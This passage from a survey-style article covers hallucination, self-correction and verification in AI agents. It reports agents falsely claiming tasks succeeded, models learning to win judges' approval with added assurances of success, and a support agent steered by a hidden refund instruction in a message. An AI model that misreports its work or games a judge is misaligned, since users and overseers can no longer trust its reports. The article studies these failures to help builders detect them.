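Models also seem to be worse at noticing errors in their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models had the knowledge to correct these mistakes. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples that almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Most of the errors tested were planted, however. When models were shown mistakes they had actually made, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Presenting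 a model's text as someone else's is therefore unlikely to reveal most of its natural errors.

A fresh context can improve a model's review of its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), models wrote fixes for software problems and rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. When the code appeared in a user's message in a fresh context, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When a model rated the code in the same response that produced it, AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because broken code got higher ratings. Stating who had written the code did not produce this effect, and allowing more reasoning did not reliably remove it. A builder who relies on self-review should at least start it in a new context.

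The errors that stronger models make may be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 66% of a set of mathematics problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model solved 94% and corrected 16.7%. The DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Test results and false reports of success

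An agent that runs its code gets information that self-review can't provide. It writes a fix, runs the tests, reads any error message and tries again. A good test seldom fails on sound code, so *f* is close to zero. With *f* at zero and the other invented values unchanged, the error rate falls from 20% to 14% and then 9.8%, and it keeps falling toward zero if the tests can expose every error. If the tests never run the code behind 40% of the errors, the rate can't fall below 8%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction improved results both with external resources and with the model alone, but that methods with external resources were steadier.

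The agent has to run the right test, though. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose server gave errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had edited the code but had no evidence that the edit worked. Restarting the server before reporting would have exposed the fault.

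Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions against the agents' records and found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had disputed, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

Customer-service agents make the same mistake. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 failed. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs (about one in ten of all airline runs). The share was similar in retail but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check and change things. Advani identified these claims by searching the last message for phrases such as "has been processed", and people agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample. The method could still count some true reports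 as false, because an agent that pays a refund that was not due and then reports paying it has failed the task but described its action correctly.

Tool results can be misleading too. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses the term "false return" for a call that returns success without performing the requested action. Other results are mixed. In one *HINTBench* (2026) example, an upload succeeds for three files and fails for two, but the agent reports that all five have arrived. The airline agent can guard against both problems by reading the booking record after it issues a refund and reporting what the record shows. This check wouldn't catch the refund on the stranger's booking.

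Requiring a model to report in a fixed format can reduce false claims of success when the failure is visible. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, such as a request to summarize a missing attachment. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. An instruction not to make unsupported claims reduced this to 9.3%. Requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. The required format also came with new wording and rules, so the experiment can't show which part helped. It also didn't include tasks in which the tool worked, so a model that always reported failure would have avoided false claims of success too.

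### What an outside verifier checks

The obvious way to check a finished run is to have another language model read it and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five models with five prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to rate runs that ended confidently as more complete, regardless of what had happened in the database. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the opposite problem with a smaller model, which called 99% of runs failures. In the loop formula, *f* would then be close to 1, so the agent would reopen almost every sound answer.

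Advani got better results from a simple classifier that learned which words and phrases accompany false success. On new tasks its AUROC was about 0.83. When it flagged 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, and its AUROC dropped to about 0.67 when transferred between airline and retail tasks. It also doesn't check the database, so it could miss false successes if an agent's style changed. A classifier like this can rank runs for human review, but it shouldn't trigger repairs by itself.

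A model does better when it checks claims one at a time against the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra. It lists the checkable claims in a coding agent's report and looks for evidence for each one in the trajectory. On 419 reports it reached a macro-F1 of 93%. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful reports.) The same model scored about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Part of the difference from Advani's results must come from the newer model, but it is also easier to judge whether the records support a claim than whether a whole task succeeded. The detector still depends on the records, so it would probably miss a false return.

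### When the user objects

Users can supply facts that no document contains, such as which of two flights they mean. But relying on them to find errors takes time and effort. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages, compared with 18% in other sessions. These cases include only errors that a user noticed and the agent then admitted.

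An agent's admission of error is weak evidence that it was wrong, because models may also apologize for correct answers. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each disputed claim with the agent's records. For 56 of 395 claims, the records were not enough to determine what had happened, even though the agent had admitted an error.

The loop formula shows how much harm an agent can do by giving in to objections. If the earlier values stay the same, but the user raises the objections and the agent abandons every sound answer the user disputes, then *m* is 1. The error rate rises from 20% to 22%, because there are four times as many sound answers as wrong ones. In this example, correction lowers the error rate only if the agent abandons fewer than three-quarters of the sound answers that the user disputes.

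In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, three models under the ordinary prompt claimed unsupported success in 85% of responses when the evidence was missing and the user demanded a choice between given answers. The rate was close to zero when the only pressure was a mention of urgency or an expected answer. The scenarios also differed in content, so the wording of the demand may not explain the whole difference.

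If the airline passenger insists that any delay over two hours earns a refund, the agent should reopen the policy and quote the clause. It should change its answer if the clause supports her or if she supplies a relevant fact, such as that the flight is now six hours late. Repeating the demand is not new evidence, but the agent should normally accept her word about which flight she wants to discuss.

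### Training on judged outputs

An agent loses the feedback it gets during a task when the task ends, unless it saves that feedback. But training on judged outputs changes the model, so a mistake in the judging can affect every later conversation.

In Advani's results, judges rated a false report of success as more complete than an honest admission of failure in 70–82% of such pairs, depending on the combination of judge and prompt, although the task had failed in both cases. A developer who used these ratings as rewards would reinforce confident false reports.

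Yang and colleagues cite two cases in which models learned to influence a judge. In the Qwen-AgentWorld project, a model that predicts what tools will return began adding assurances of success to its predictions. The judge gave these predictions higher scores, but they were no more accurate. In the SALMON project, the assistant appended claims that its own answers were helpful or perfect, until the developers added a principle against this. Such tactics don't work on every judge. In another test they cite, fixed persuasive text that ignored the question won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

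A reward based on the final state of the database would remove the advantage of sounding successful. But if a failed task earns zero whatever the agent reports, the reward does not encourage the agent to admit the failure, just as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized give no credit for "I don't know." The developer would have to reward accurate reports separately, by checking them against the records.

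Training a model to detect errors also has limits. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, trained two small models on 5,000 pairs, each consisting of a sound text and a copy with planted errors. Both models improved on new examples made in the same way. On tests from other sources, they improved on Chinese texts but got worse on English texts and agent trajectories.

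### Finding the step to repair

An agent has to know where a trajectory went wrong to repair it. If a search for cancelled flights returned a clause that led the agent to promise a refund by mistake, rewriting the final message is not enough, because the agent may reread the clause and promise the refund again. Starting over repeats sound work and may repeat a payment.

When an agent takes a harmful action, the cause is often an earlier step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and confirms it. The refund call only carries out the decision made one step earlier. To find the cause, a developer can change a step and rerun the ones after it, as in the earlier test of written reasoning.

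In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest step where substituting a correct one, and continuing from there, would turn the wrong final result into a right one. Human annotators identified these steps by reading the trajectories, with help from solutions written by language models, and initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases.

The benchmark has 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, with an average of 7.6 steps each. Of these, 443 contain a hallucination from one of five categories. The table shows how often models located the step responsible for the hallucination. Random guessing would find it 8.7% of the time.

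| Category | Example | Average of five proprietary models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A subgoal that does not fit the task | 26.9% | 25.4% |
| Retrieval | A misleading search query or summary | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| Reasoning | A wrong inference or calculation | 54.9% | 64.4% |
| Human interaction | A user's false statement that enters the task | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| Tool use | A missing call or a wrong argument | 11.6% | 14.6% |
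| All | | 35.7% | 41.1% |

Gemini located 41.1%, the best result with the standard prompt. GPT-5 located 32.7% with that prompt and 42.7% when it read the trajectory one step at a time, which took more than three times as many tokens. Eight open models averaged 10.9%, hardly better than guessing. Longer trajectories were harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% on those with up to five steps to 23.9% on those with eleven or more. Liu and colleagues kept only trajectories on which four language models had disagreed, so typical cases are probably easier.

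These results limit *dr*, the share of errors that a round repairs in the loop formula. An error that the model fails to notice counts as a miss in the table, so the percentages combine detection and location. Suppose an agent fixes 80% of the steps it locates and has no other way to repair an error. If it locates 41.1% of errors, *dr* is about 0.33, close to the value in the earlier example. At the 11.6% average for tool use, *dr* is only 0.09. One round would then reduce an error rate of 20% to 19.7%, and further rounds could never bring it below 17.7%.

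Newer models score higher on a newer test, but the rise from 41% to 76% does not measure progress. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models, and the best located the first bad step in 76% of the English trajectories and 68% of the Chinese ones that it had already correctly flagged as hallucinated. No model correctly classified more than about 72% of the English trajectories as hallucinated or sound. Each bad trajectory also contained a single planted error, which may be easier to find than the source of a natural failure.

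Telling a model where its error is may not be enough for it to correct the error. Li found that hints about the location of an error made all three models worse at correcting their mathematics. If the airline agent is told that its third step is wrong, it also needs the delay clause. With only the cancellation clause, it may replace one unsupported rule with another.

Many failures have no single faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed airline and retail runs, looking for a database change that made the goal impossible to reach. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped or transferred the customer to a human while the task could still be completed. Benchmarks often label the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, so on three of their test sets, a rule that always named the last step was right 67–96% of the time. An agent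 that has merely given up needs to notice that the task is unfinished and continue, rather than undo a step.

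## Combining methods over a long task

A builder can give one agent several of these safeguards, so that it retrieves its sources, abstains when unsure and sends its drafts to a verifier. Some errors will still get through, and a long task gives them many chances. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that nothing corrects, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 50 steps is

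1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this formula for the task length at which the chance of an error-free run falls to one half. That length is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the chance that a step is right. It is 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 steps when *p* is 99.9%.

The formula counts all errors equally, but many, such as an unnecessary search, do no harm, and the agent may repair others later. If half the errors are harmless and the agent eventually repairs 60% of the rest, the 1% error rate per step falls to 0.2%, and the chance of a lasting, harmful error in 50 steps is 9.5%.

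An error can also make later ones more likely. This doesn't change the 39.5%, which depends only on the first error, but it adds errors to the runs that go wrong. If the first error raises the rate from 1% to 5% for the remaining steps, runs with at least one error contain 2.3 errors on average instead of 1.3.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues looked for this effect in a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

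Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were nearly perfect, so a long context alone did not make them inaccurate. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

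Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the test counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, right or wrong. A reasoning model can therefore be marked correct on every later turn and still report a wrong total.

Other remedies worked less well. Prompting Gemma models to recheck the total at each turn helped at first, but this filled their context sooner. Deleting old turns also helped, though an agent can delete only the turns it no longer needs. Sinha and colleagues estimate that 20% to 48% of failures on three more realistic agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is loose because they searched annotations for repeated mistakes, which can have other causes.

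### Long conversations

HalluHard's hallucination rates also rose over the conversation in the fields with citations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied a related problem in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. They revealed complete instructions, such as a mathematics problem, one piece at a time. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. (The paper's introduction instead gives a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of 28%.) The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then rely on it.

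Newer models still have this weakness. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found gaps of 13.7 points on a 100-point scale for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. To see how much the models' own replies contributed, they replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. It improved results on function calls and worsened them on code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are worth building on.

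They also replaced one reply at a time in 157 failed conversations about tasks that the same model had solved when given the complete instruction. At least one replacement turned the failure into a success in 48.4% of these conversations. This figure overstates the harm done by single replies, since each conversation got about six attempts and some would have succeeded by chance. But in a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, editing a reply still gained 8.5 points over regenerating the later turns without an edit. The harmful replies were no more common near the end of a conversation than earlier, so a rule that selects replies by age would not find them.

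### Summaries, memories and hand-offs

A false statement can outlast the conversation that produced it. Each time a model rewrites the statement, it may drop some of the information that would have shown it to be false.

| Where the statement is | What the agent reads (invented) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "She may be asking about a cancelled flight" | Nothing, since her message is still there |
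| Summary | "Next step: refund the cancelled flight" | The word "may", and her message |
| Stored memory | "Her Friday flight was cancelled" | Any sign that this was a guess |
| Hand-off to a payments agent | "Cancellation confirmed, refund due" | The fact that nobody confirmed it |

Agents need summaries because their history eventually outgrows the context. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 270 runs of an agent that used the summary prompt from OpenClaw, a popular agent system. After setting aside failures caused by a faulty test scenario, they traced each of the other 35 failures to the action that caused it. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in a summary. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and three entries contradicted a tool result. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested.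 The summary recorded a plan to send "the comma-separated movie list", so the agent sent every title it had found.

Such entries are common because summary prompts often request them; 21 of 29 prompts from agent systems requested decisions or next steps. A judge model found no source for up to 67.7% of the open to-dos, compared with 3.4% of exact identifiers. A plan that appears in no tool result isn't necessarily false, and most runs succeeded even though the summaries had about four unsupported decisions or to-dos each. But the agent can't tell these unsupported entries from established facts.

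Min and Chen's remedy deletes any entry that has no source each time the program writes a summary. It raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, though the smallest gain was only two tasks out of 95. Deleting entries can't restore what a summary left out. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents working from a summary were also worse at recognizing that a task was finished.

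Stored memory carries statements from one conversation to the next. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract and save facts from conversations. In the test conversations, someone mentioned that Alice had become an administrator. She later lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Both products stored her promotion without qualification, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 access requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. When the promotion and its reversal were in the same session, the agent granted none.

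Labels did not reliably prevent wrong grants. In a similar test, marking the memory "unverified" cut one model's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but had no effect on two others. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was right. Letting them check a staff directory worked much better. Three models then decided every case correctly, though the directory in this test was never wrong.

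A builder can also check facts before storing them. *ConsistencyGate*, by Zhang and Li (2026), prompts a model five times to rate how strongly the context supports a new fact, and stores the fact only if the average score is at least 0.7. In one test with 50 true and 50 false facts, the reported rates imply that it blocked 35 of the false ones but also 21 of the true ones. In another, with 41 of each, it blocked 19 false and 3 true. Each blocked true fact leaves a gap that the agent may later fill with a guess. *HaluMem*, by Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), separately scores the extraction of facts, the updating of old ones and the final answers to find where such a system goes wrong. They found that errors built up in the first two stages and passed into the answers.

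Hand-offs between agents can remove doubts that the first agent had. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which several web pages repeat a claim from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum guess. GPT-4o correctly marked 97 of the claims as weak when asked about the sources. But when it wrote a briefing and then answered from the briefing alone, 76 of its 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the briefing cut this to 3. GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted none of the weak claims when they read the pages themselves.

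The label's accuracy depends on the model that writes it. GPT-4o-mini noticed only 23 of the weak claims, so attaching its label reduced the unsupported answers only from 96 to 73. When a weak labeler wrongly marked 41 claims as well supported, four other models presented them as fact in 159 of 164 cases. A label should therefore come with information that the next agent can check. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing the source, date, author and supporting evidence with each memory.

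### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 30% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the formula given earlier for two dependent steps gives 15.3%.

The difference grows as a builder adds more checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out a case in which half of the answers are initially wrong, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and no check rejects a right answer.

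| Checks that an answer must pass | Accepted answers that are wrong, independent checks | Accepted answers that are wrong, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Later checks help less because the errors that reach them have already passed the earlier ones. If every check misses the same tenth of the errors, 9.1% of accepted answers will be wrong however many checks the builder adds.

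Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired open models and judged the same claims using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Making each check more accurate often helps more than making their errors less correlated. For example, if two checks each miss 30% of errors, the same drop in correlation would reduce the share of errors that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each miss rate to 20% would reduce it to 9.8%.

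Some checkers seem to make different mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the errors both models make as a percentage of the errors either makes, two independent checkers that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. These models may therefore have been close to independent, depending on their error rates. Whether the layers of protection in agent systems fail independently enough is a key unanswered question, according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026).

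A builder can measure this by running both checks on a sample of the agent's own errors, not planted ones, and counting how many pass both. The builder should repeat the measurement after changing the agent's model, because *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often.

The surest way to make two checks differ is to give them different evidence. A program that compares the passenger's name with the name on the booking would stop the refund to a stranger, even if every model that reread the transcript approved it. Executable tests also miss some errors, but not because the agent's message is convincing. A human reviewer adds little if she sees only the agent's summary, so she needs the passenger's original message and the booking record.

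### The costs of more checks

False alarms accumulate over a long task just as errors do. A check that wrongly stops 5% of sound steps will interrupt a flawless 50-step run 2.5 times on average, and 92% of such runs will be interrupted at least once. Adding checks also increases false alarms. Two independent checks that each reject 10% of right answers will together withhold 19% of them. Han shows that extra checks can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable, if the errors that nearly always pass outnumber the right answers that nearly always pass.

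Checks also take time and money. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. In the survey, "verification tax" means the time engineers spend double-checking agents. Only 58% of respondents said they could reliably catch an invented answer. Splunk sells monitoring software, and respondents were rating their own ability.

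A new safeguard can make a system worse if people rely on it too much. Suppose a user who reads every confirmation request misses 20% of the errors in them. The builder adds a verifier that misses 30%, and if the user stayed as careful, only 6% would get past both. But she now approves most requests without reading them and misses 70% of the errors that reach her. Together they miss 21%, slightly more than the 20% she missed alone. Asking her to confirm only the steps she can judge may protect her better than asking about every step.

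### Where to spend the checks

An agent with a limited number of checks may choose the wrong things to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories about a business and let them look up the sources of two before making a decision. One memory was a warning against reusing a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn it. The agents looked up that memory only about a fifth of the time, and their decisions agreed with the current record in 34 of 150 runs. When the experimenter assigned one of the two lookups to the warning, the decisions agreed with the current record in 145 of 150 runs.

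Someone building an agent usually won't know which memory matters, as the experimenter did. But a one-sentence rule worked about as well in a similar test. It told the agents to prefer memories that state a limit on an action they are considering. Both tests made the decision depend on one outdated warning, so the gain in ordinary work is probably smaller.

A builder can choose among checks by multiplying the chance of an error by the loss it would cause and by the share of such errors that the check would catch. The example below uses invented figures, with each check catching 70% of errors.

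| What to check | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund that the airline can't reverse | 5% | $240 | $8.40 |
| A note that the flight was cancelled, which five later conversations will use | 5% | $100 | $3.50 |
| Lounge opening hours, which no retrieved document contains | 30% | $5 | $1.05 |

Irreversible actions usually come first, though the builder can sometimes make an action reversible instead, for example by holding each refund for an hour. The teams in Splunk's survey already gave agents mostly work such as tuning alerts, where a mistake is easy to undo, and about a quarter of respondents never let agents write new code.

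The next priority is to check claims that later steps will rely on. It is best to check them when the agent writes them into a summary, a memory or a hand-off, because even strong models often fail to identify afterward which step caused an error. Priority rises with the number of steps that will use a claim, so a note used in thousands of conversations should be checked before any single refund.

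Facts outside the agent's sources are the most likely to be wrong, but the agent can often leave them out. If the passenger asks about the lounge's hours, the agent can look them up or tell her that it doesn't know, and neither reply needs approval from a second model.

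## Counting hallucinations: scores, denominators and judges

A builder who wants to compare expected losses needs error rates, but can seldom take them directly from a published hallucination rate. In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 51%, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a review of the launch figures by the technology news site TNW. Both figures can be right, because the two companies asked different questions and may well have divided the errors by different totals.

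### Wrong answers as a share of what?

Artificial Analysis uses a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. Models answer without tools, and a grader marks each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Then

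hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted),

net score = correct − incorrect, both as percentages of all questions.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the most correct answers, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Another 21% are not correct, counting those 12%, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. (Rounding in the published scores allows anything from 51% to 63%.)

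Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes it as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Its net score can't exceed 64, the third-highest score on the page, so its accuracy is between 45% and about 66%. The table shows a worked case near each end of that range.

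| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% correct | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 790 | 450 | 650 |
| Wrong | 120 | 23 | 15 |
| Partial or unanswered | 90 | 527 | 335 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12.0% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 13.2% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 4% | 4% |

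The share of all questions that the model answers wrongly shows how often a user gets a false answer. The share of the model's answers that are wrong shows how far to trust the answers it gives. The last row shows how often the model states something false when it doesn't produce the right answer.

Carbon does better on all three, but Fable gives at least 140 more right answers per thousand. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer cancels *L* right ones, Fable is more useful when *L* is below about 1.3, and Carbon is when *L* is above about 3.5. Between those values, the result depends on Carbon's exact accuracy. A researcher who checks every answer would probably prefer Fable, while an airline that has to honor whatever its agent promises would prefer Carbon.

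The last row is especially relevant to agents that can search, because an abstention can trigger a lookup and a confident wrong answer usually won't. If the models behaved the same way with a search tool, Fable would skip the lookup on more than half of the questions that needed one. Carbon would skip it on 4%, but it would also search on many questions that Fable answers correctly from memory.

The last row has an awkward property, which is that it can rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to 45 of the 90 questions that it now leaves unanswered or answers only in part. It would still give 120 wrong answers, but its rate would go from 57% to 120/165, or 73%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and gives one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, Fable's 45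 extra right answers would lower its contribution to the index from 10.0 points to 9.7. (If it learned the answers to 45 questions it now gets wrong, the rate would fall to 45% and the contribution would rise.)

People also misread the hallucination rate. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post, says in its summary line that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. As the post explains further down, the rates were 86% and 28% of the questions each model failed to answer correctly. Suppose GPT-5.5 answered 60% of all questions correctly and GLM-5.2 answered 30% (both figures are invented). GPT-5.5 would then get 34% of all questions wrong and GLM-5.2 would get 20% wrong, which is less than a twofold difference. Of the answers each model gave, GLM-5.2's would be wrong slightly more often, 40% against 36%.

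### Claims, responses and tasks

An evaluator who checks longer answers also has to choose between counting claims and counting responses. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, gives both. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI could therefore report a 65% reduction in hallucinations by counting claims or a 78% reduction by counting responses.

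The two measures are only loosely related. O3's responses contained about nine claims on average. If its errors were independent and all of them counted, about 70% of its responses would have had at least one error. The actual figure is much lower, partly because the response measure ignores minor errors and probably also because errors cluster in harder conversations.

Aigazine, a news site, reports figures from a later OpenAI system card that used a different set of prompts. About 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 7.3% of its responses had a major error. Compared with the results on the earlier prompts, the error rate was much lower per claim but higher per response.

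Vectara's summarization leaderboard reports the share of summaries that contain a hallucination, as TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* explains, so a summary with one unsupported detail counts as much as one with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 2.6% on that leaderboard. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, its rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's 28%, according to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Summarizing a supplied document is much easier than recalling obscure facts, and the two rates also have different denominators.

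For an agent, the natural denominator is often the number of tasks. Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which agents produce legal documents, has 120 private tasks. Three judges each decide whether a document meets every criterion, and a document with any material hallucination gets no credit. This rule makes sense for legal work, where one invented precedent can ruin a filing. It also makes the score very sensitive to claims wrongly flagged as hallucinations. These false alarms accumulate over the claims in a document, as they do over the steps of a long task.

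### How much of the rate is willingness to refuse

A common objection to AA-Omniscience is that its hallucination rate partly measures how readily a model declines to answer. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Small models generally know fewer facts, so its low rate presumably comes from declining many questions.

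The net score partly solves this problem, because a model that declines every question scores zero, which is now far below Fable's 67. But when Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth.

There is good evidence that instructions alone can change the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues also ran the SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, described earlier, with a note added to each question telling the model that only correct answers earn credit, so it should guess if unsure.

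| Share of all questions | GPT-5-mini, plain | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, plain | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 98% | 97% | 99% |

Adding one note raised GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate, calculated with the AA-Omniscience formula, from 25% to 98%, even though the model's knowledge was unchanged. The note also eliminated o4-mini's lead over it in accuracy.

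This doesn't make the plain result meaningless. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. If it kept the right answers it already had, roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was correct, compared with 43% of the answers it had volunteered, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Forcing answers is a simple test for any model with a low hallucination rate. If the answers it withheld are right about as often as those it gave, the model is declining at random, and its low rate is weak evidence that it can recognize when it doesn't know the answer.

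### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues' main experiment tests whether their proposal to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all the SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method is a simple consistency check:

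1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

GPT-4.1 graded the results. Each table cell gives the average score without the check, then with it. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores minus the penalty.

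| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty (ordinary accuracy) | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
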